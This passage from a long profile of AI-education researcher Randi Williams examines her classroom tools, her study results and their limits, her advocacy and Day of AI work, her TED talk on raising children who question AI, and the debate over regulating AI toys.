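Williams and her coauthors credited embedded ethics with helping pupils imagine what AI might do to society. It may have helped, but every pupil in the study learned ethics this way, so there was no comparison group. The paper relied on earlier research by Skirpan and colleagues in computer science courses for its claim that embedded ethics works better than separate lessons. Teachers handpicked the pupils, 71 percent of whom called themselves tech savvy. Many of the results come from fewer than 20 pupils. The testing ended with the workshops, so it is unclear how much the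 pupils remembered a few months later.

### Tools for building and checking projects

Williams led some of the software projects behind these lessons and supervised students on others. PoseBlocks, the software for Dancing with AI, adds blocks to Scratch that track a person's hands, body and face through a camera. For example, a pupil can program a character to tell someone to smile when the software detects a furrowed brow. Jordan built PoseBlocks with Nisha Devasia, Jenna Hong, Williams and Breazeal. Williams says she supervised the team, whose members had taken an MIT course, probably the one on AI education that Breazeal taught with Hal Abelson.

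PoseBlocks also let pupils see that a technical choice can be an ethical one. The pupils trained one model on whole images and another on poses, which record only the positions of a person's joints. The image model could recognize objects as well as people, but the pose model ignored the background and revealed less about the person on camera. Of the ten pupils who completed the worksheet, five noticed that the pose model used joint positions.

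ML Blocks came out of Williams's internship at Microsoft Research. She was the lead author, with Michał Moskal and Peli de Halleux. Users combine blocks to create TinyML models, which are small enough to run on microcontrollers.

Tejal Reddy, an MIT student whom Williams mentored, worked with her and Breazeal to build the tool that lets pupils train text classifiers inside Scratch. The three then built LevelUp, which checks those classifiers automatically. Reddy explains in *Automatic Assessment of Block-Based Machine Learning Projects* that LevelUp gives continuous feedback on what users have done well and what they could improve. To test it, the researchers had each participant build one project with LevelUp and one without. *LevelUp* (Reddy, Williams and Breazeal, 2022) won a best paper award at a conference on visual programming languages.

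Feedback during a project could help pupils catch mistakes like the dog-food classifier's, which they might otherwise discover only when someone grades their work. Feedback on whom a mistake would hurt is harder to automate. Sparki, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT, comments on pupils' ideas, shows interest in them and helps with programming. Williams describes it in *Sparki* as a collaborator and not a tutor. According to Georgia Tech's *IC Spring Seminar Series with Guest Speaker Randi Williams*, LevelUp and Sparki together were meant to encourage both good programming and ethical thinking.

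Williams had argued that friendly machines could make children vulnerable, which is in some tension with using Sparki, a friendly machine that encourages them. Sparki could be a good subject for the lesson it assists with, if pupils also ask how it produces its advice and when that advice might be wrong.

### Impact.AI and the robot translator

In her thesis, Williams argued that AI lessons should help young people see themselves as "technosocial change agents," able to use technology to make society fairer. She asked what pupils should know about AI and how to design lessons that teach it, then evaluated how far her own lessons helped pupils learn and identify with the field. Her answer to what they should know was a framework called Impact.AI, which has three parts:

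- **Concepts** are facts and ideas about AI, such as how machines learn from data and how AI affects society.
- **Practices** are things pupils can do, namely build AI, analyze it and communicate about it.
- **Perspectives** are beliefs about using AI responsibly, and about oneself as someone who can work with it and change it.

She recommended designing lessons with hands-on activities, embedded ethics, low costs and few prerequisites. The perspectives are the most ambitious part of the framework, because a pupil might understand classifiers well and still think that AI is for other people.

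In *Dr. R.O. Bott Will See You Now*, Williams, Alghowinem and Breazeal tested AI for Wellbeing, a course based on the framework. It taught pupils to design chatbots that promote health and happiness. Twenty-three pupils aged 10 to 15 and five teachers met online for two hours a day over five days. The researchers mailed Jibo robots to the pupils' homes. The course also used LevelUp and Sparki, but the study did not measure what either tool contributed. For ethics, pupils used design justice, an approach that puts marginalized communities first. They asked who had taken part in designing a system, who benefited from it and who was harmed by it, and practiced these questions on classroom rules before applying them to AI.

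The average score on a short knowledge test rose from 61 to 71 percent, a rise that was not statistically significant (p = 0.29). Scores on machine learning doubled from 32 to 64 percent. But 17 pupils took the first test and only 11 took the second, and the researchers did not match each pupil's two scores. If the weaker pupils skipped the second test, the average could have risen even if no one had learned anything.

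Pupils rated themselves significantly higher at using AI for social good, analyzing its ethical consequences and presenting it. Their projects are a better check on these skills than their self-ratings. Seventeen handed in the ethics part, and 11 of them named a relevant stakeholder. Only ten filled in the section on good and bad effects, and eight of them named a possible harm. Most pupils who attempted these parts succeeded, but many skipped some of the work, and Williams and colleagues wished more had finished.

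The study also compared pupils from groups that are underrepresented in technology with the other pupils. At the start, none of the underrepresented pupils agreed that they could rely on their AI skills, while all the others did. By the end, one underrepresented pupil agreed. Half of the underrepresented pupils felt that they belonged in AI at the start, and all but two did by the end. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, but taken at face value, they suggest that ten hours of teaching can help pupils feel that they belong in AI without making them confident in their skills.

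The girl who turned Jibo into a medical translator was a 13-year-old in this workshop. Jibo spoke only English on its own, but pupils could use translation blocks to make it speak other languages. Of the 23 pupils, 13 spoke a language other than English at home. Many of the 23 had trouble with chatbots before because of their accents or because they wanted to use another language.

The girl listed both the risk to translators' jobs and the benefit of not having to bring translators in. She had noticed that the same change could help a doctor and hurt an interpreter, as the exercise intended. She did not list the danger that Jibo might mistranslate a symptom and harm the patient she wanted to help, which would have connected the ethics to how the system works.

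### Building AI and questioning it

Researchers disagree about what AI lessons usually leave out. Williams and her coauthors wrote that most courses emphasize building AI and overlook analyzing and communicating about it. *Teaching Machine Learning Fundamentals with LEGO Robotics* (2026) makes nearly the opposite criticism, that most work covers ethics or applications and treats the algorithms as black boxes. Both criticisms can be right, because a pupil can build a working classifier in Teachable Machine without seeing the mathematics inside it.

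Williams's courses did explain some algorithms, but the pupils who thought that neural networks count sides had only partly understood them. The LEGO paper also argues that block-based programming still distracts pupils with the details of making a program work. Teachers in Williams's study had seen some of this and reported that pupils struggled mostly with programming.

A newer framework from Vanderbilt University is closer to Williams's. In *AI is shaping kids. What if kids could shape AI, too?*, Kiilerich (2026) reports that Golnaz Arastoopour Irgens and Sarah Burriss want teachers to include ethical and critical thinking about AI in any lesson. Pupils would ask who designed a tool, where its data came from, whether it represents them and whether it helps them reach their goals. They would then consider how to improve the tool, or whether they want to use it at all.

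Williams's pupils asked similar questions about data and design, then built something. Building is an advantage if young people are using digital technology less creatively, as Kiilerich reports from the 2025 results of an international study of pupils. But a week that ends with everyone presenting a project gives pupils more practice at improving AI than at deciding to do without it.

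## Advocacy, Day of AI and public views since the doctorate

Teachers handpicked the children who took part in Williams's largest study of middle school pupils. Many other children never get the chance to take such a course. For years Williams has also worked on access to AI, including both who gets to learn about it and who gets to design it. People who never learn how AI works are unlikely to join the teams that build it, and without them a team can easily overlook the people its product fails.

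### Black in Robotics and Brave Behind Bars

In 2021 Williams began helping to run the Boston chapter of Black in Robotics, a network for Black researchers, engineers and students in the field. MIT Media Lab calls her a founding director. She seems to have shared the post, since she lists herself as co-director in her CV and the Mozilla Foundation calls her founding co-director.

The next summer she taught in Brave Behind Bars, an introductory computer science course for people in prison, under MIT's Educational Justice Initiative and its computer science laboratory. Marisa Gaetz, Martin Nisser and Emily Harburg led the course. Williams co-taught the introduction to JavaScript, which makes web pages interactive, held office hours and helped students with their projects. The course taught programming rather than AI, but programming can be the first barrier to learning AI. Teachers in her middle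 school workshops had reported that pupils struggled with programming more than with anything else.

Her CV also lists single workshops "to broaden participation in AI." In 2023, for example, she taught two sessions on generative AI for Innovators for Purpose and one at the Possible Zone on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The CV doesn't include attendance or results, so it is unclear whether the workshops led anyone to study AI.

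### The Algorithmic Justice League

After finishing her doctorate in 2024, Williams joined the Algorithmic Justice League, which uses both art and research in its campaigns. The better-supported title for her role there is program manager, which both she and Mozilla use, although Roadtrip Nation lists her as an AI researcher.

In her interview with Mozilla, she argued that the harms of AI are systemic and that AI systems, though they look new, continue existing discrimination and often make it worse. Her main evidence was Gender Shades, an early League paper on systems with high overall accuracy that did poorly on people with feminine features and people with darker skin. An average can easily hide such differences. If a program is right about 99 percent of 900 light-skinned faces and 65 percent of 100 dark-skinned ones, its overall accuracy is 95.6 percent, although it gets more than a third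 of the dark-skinned faces wrong.

Williams argued that people trying to prevent systemic harm have to work across the whole system. For a campaign on AI in education and students' biometric rights (their rights over data such as face scans), the League brought together students, school administrators and technologists. She said the discussion identified a range of unintended harms and proposals for change, but she did not say whether any school had acted on them.

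She also wanted social scientists on the teams that design AI, and said that "we need to pay them like we pay engineers." She thought people who understood the social causes of bias would be best equipped to deal with generative AI's biased pictures of people, which so far had only "superficial fixes." She added that engineers like her are not the smartest people in the room, though others often assume so.

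Pay is a sensible thing to ask for because it is a fair sign of whose advice a company takes seriously. But a well-paid sociologist who cannot delay a product may change little. Mozilla's interviewer added that the people AI harms most are even better equipped to explain how to make it work for them. One of Williams's pupils had run into this problem when designing for homeless people.

Williams also told Mozilla that she admired the AI work of Melalogic, which collects images of skin conditions on darker skin and lets people get advice from Black skin care professionals. She thought parts of the service might later be automated to reach more people. The images could help with the weakness that Gender Shades exposed, since a program can't learn to recognize what is missing from its examples.

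In her keynote at UMBC, Williams returned to the people technology leaves out. Her slides, *Building the Next Generation of Responsible AI Creators* (Williams, 2025), begin with a mock error message, "Face not found." Later she showed a self-portrait she had made by asking an image generator for string art of a smiling Black American woman with a colorful afro. She then showed portraits by the artist Bisa Butler, who recalled that as a child she had no black crayon to draw herself with, so she spent hours mixing about ten others to get the color. Williams probably meant that people can make something good with a tool nobody designed for them, but they have to notice what it lacks.

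### Day of AI

By April 2025 Williams had moved to Day of AI as research lead. Schoolteachers and researchers from MIT's RAISE initiative develop its lessons, which come with teacher training. Some of the lessons grew out of her research. In *The Myth of the Digital Native*, a post on the organization's website, she directs readers to upgraded versions of her preschool activities. She also recommends a ten-minute trivia game about common misconceptions, for upper elementary through high school classes, and the Family AI Toolkit, a set of videos and conversation cards. Day of AI made the toolkit with Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on media.

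More than 30,000 people in over 170 countries had registered on Day of AI's website by the time of Williams's keynote in April 2025. Registrations are a rough measure of access, because a registered teacher might have taught the lessons to several classes or only glanced at them. UMBC reported in 2025 that thousands of teachers around the world used How to Train Your Robot, while Williams had put its reach at about 50 teachers over four years. The larger number may include people who found the materials online.

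Williams also presented a survey in which teachers rated their knowledge of AI, on a scale from 0 to 10, at 3.8 before Day of AI and 6.0 after it. Their optimism about AI rose from 5.6 to 7.1. Her slides do not give the number of teachers, and people often misjudge how much they know. The rise in optimism is harder to interpret, because lessons that teach people to question AI could make them more worried. One teacher felt more optimistic after learning of "a concerted effort to teach our youth," a reason that has more to do with schools than with AI.

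The survey relied on teachers' opinions of how much the program had helped pupils. Results for seven outcomes, such as pupils understanding how AI works and believing they can shape its future, ranged from 46 to 79 percent. Although teachers can see whether a class is interested, they need a test to find out whether pupils can explain a biased classifier.

Williams argues for reaching so many people because AI is coming anyway. She told UMBC that it is "like a big wave approaching us" and that she wants "everyone riding the wave." This is a good argument for teaching everyone, but people can't control a wave, so the comparison fits awkwardly with her other view, that people should decide what AI does. She ended a TED talk with that view a year later.

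### The TED talk

Williams gave the talk on May 14, 2026, at Play@TED, an event about play that TED held with the LEGO Group and the LEGO Foundation. Her post for Day of AI sets out the main argument. Many of the details come from a machine-written summary, Recall's *How to Raise Kids Who Question AI* (2026), which is less reliable.

Williams began with early radios, whose components were visible until manufacturers enclosed them in sleek cases made of Bakelite, an early plastic. Radios became more popular, but their owners could no longer see how they worked. She argued that friendly voices, smooth interfaces and children's toys now hide AI in the same way.

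The comparison has limits. Someone who opened a radio could follow the wires from part to part, but a child who cuts open a talking plush toy will probably find a microphone, a speaker and a wireless chip. The AI usually runs on a company's servers, and even its developers struggle to interpret the numbers inside it. Children therefore have to learn about it from how it behaves, or by building a simpler machine.

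Her next premise was that children come to trust technology whose workings they cannot see. Williams thinks it is a myth that children are "digital natives" who learn how technology works by growing up with it, as adults often assume. She thinks they "are figuring it out just like the rest of us." Children are also more likely than adults to treat an object as alive. Because AI devices imitate intelligence and friendliness so well, she writes, children learn to "trust them more than they trust themselves" and may rely on them too much. In the talk she described a kindergartner who already thought of the voice assistant at home as her best friend.

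Her experiments do not support a claim quite that strong. Children accepted some of the doll Cayla's moral judgments, but nearly all refused to open the treat box, so they seem to have trusted the doll on only some things.

Recall also mentions a study of 30 children aged 3 to 11, who met robots, talking dolls, chatbots and virtual assistants. This matches none of the four studies of children and talking machines that Williams helped publish in 2017 and 2018. The closest is the 2017 study, which had 26 children, none older than 10, and no doll. The maze study had 30 children, but they did not try all those devices. Williams may have rounded the number or combined studies, or the summary may be wrong. The summary also describes a child who asked Alexa what sloths eat, got no answer and tried a second Alexa. This seems to be wrong, because in the published study the child, Violet, had a Google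 Home as the other speaker.

Williams has also seen children question AI systems instead of trusting them. They ask Alexa how old it is, ask Google whether they may eat it, or offer Cozmo an apple. She thinks the children are investigating what kind of thing the machine is, and she wants adults to join in. A parent can ask why a system gave a certain answer or who made the rules behind it. Parents don't need expertise in AI to do this, since they can be just as curious as their children.

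Her best example came from the rock-paper-scissors game in PopBots. One child, frustrated that the robot kept winning, followed a suggestion to teach it false rules and won every game.

The sabotage works because the false rules don't affect the robot's predictions but make it choose a losing reply, such as rock when it predicts paper. The better it predicts, the more reliably it loses, so the habits that once made a child lose now help the child win. An unpredictable child would not win every time, because if they switched to scissors, for instance, the robot's rock would beat them.

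The trick led to a conversation about how people give AI its rules, whether to trust it, and why children should check its answers with an adult. Williams concluded that AI is not magic, and that children can learn to write and rewrite its rules. TED's podcast description of *How to raise kids who question AI* calls this "teaching kids to break the things they love."

A four-year-old can literally rewrite the rules of PopBots on a tablet. But a modern chatbot learns most of its behavior from huge amounts of text, not from rules that developers write, and a child at home cannot retrain it. Rewriting the rules of such a system has to mean demanding a different product or growing up to build one, which again depends on who gets into the field.

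It is also unclear whether taking a robot apart makes it seem less like a person. In Williams's preschool study, the children who learned the most were more likely to see robots as smart and humanlike. She did not test whether they relied on machines less afterward.

### Families, toy makers and regulators

One objection to the talk is that it leaves families to deal with problems that toy makers cause and regulators could prevent. Williams's own warnings strengthen this objection. According to Recall, she said that AI devices can confuse and frustrate children and expose them to manipulation, inappropriate content and security breaches. She also said that companies design many toys sold as educational or screen-free to be addictive, and that they want a child's trust so they can advertise or sell subscriptions.

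Williams told Mozilla that AI harms are systemic. If she is right, conversations at home cannot be the whole remedy, because a six-year-old's questions will not make a toy more secure or change how its maker earns money. These conversations also work best in families that have time for them, which makes access unequal.

Others have given governments more of the responsibility. *What happens when the toy talks back?*, a commentary from the Washington research institution Brookings, argues that regulators, educators and industry share responsibility. It recommends regulating what data a toy collects, how it responds to a child who is emotional or confused, and whether it adds to or replaces the child's human relationships.

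California State Senator Steve Padilla introduced a bill for a four-year moratorium on making and selling AI companion chatbots for children under 18, according to CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026). By November, the trade blog toynews-online.biz was reporting in *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026) that the state would pause sales of AI chatbot toys for children under 16 from January 1.

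Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which partnered with Day of AI on the family toolkit, considers toy makers' safeguards against problematic content insufficient, though better than those in chatbots made for adults, according to Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026).

Regulation could keep badly secured toys out of shops, but children would still need the lessons to learn to doubt a fluent answer from a phone. Williams similarly advises parents not to rely on strict rules alone at home, and to help children use technology in ways that fit the family's values.

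*Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season*, published by Brookings in November 2026, gave parents blunter advice. It says that a good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy," and that AI toys often break this rule of thumb. Williams said that a smart toy creates a digital presence in a child's private life and that parents should evaluate it carefully before letting it into the home, but she did not tell them to avoid buying AI toys altogether.

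She might well accept the rule of thumb, since children do most of the work when they build and program a PopBot, and much less when a plush toy keeps the conversation going. A family can also easily follow both pieces of advice by not buying the AI toy and by practicing asking hard questions to the assistant on a parent's phone.

### The move to Carnegie Mellon

"Running my own research lab has been my dream for years," Williams told UMBC in 2025, when it announced that she would join Carnegie Mellon's Human-Computer Interaction Institute the next summer. In an April 6 notice, *CSEE alumna Dr. Randi Williams to give URCAD 29 keynote 4/16* (2025), UMBC wrote that she would start as a research professor in July 2026, but in a profile published five days later it gave her new title as assistant professor.

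Assistant professor is more likely the correct title. The profile is later and more detailed, and it quotes Williams about the move. Assistant professor is also the usual rank for someone so soon after a doctorate. In her keynote that month, she invited people to join her at Carnegie Mellon as master's or doctoral students in fall 2026, so she evidently expected to have a research group.

It is unconfirmed whether Williams has started at Carnegie Mellon. Her post about the May 2026 talk still gives her title as Day of AI research lead. Summify's *Can Play Change the World?*, a machine-written summary of the TED event, describes her as a professor at Carnegie Mellon, but the event took place before the summer she was due to begin.
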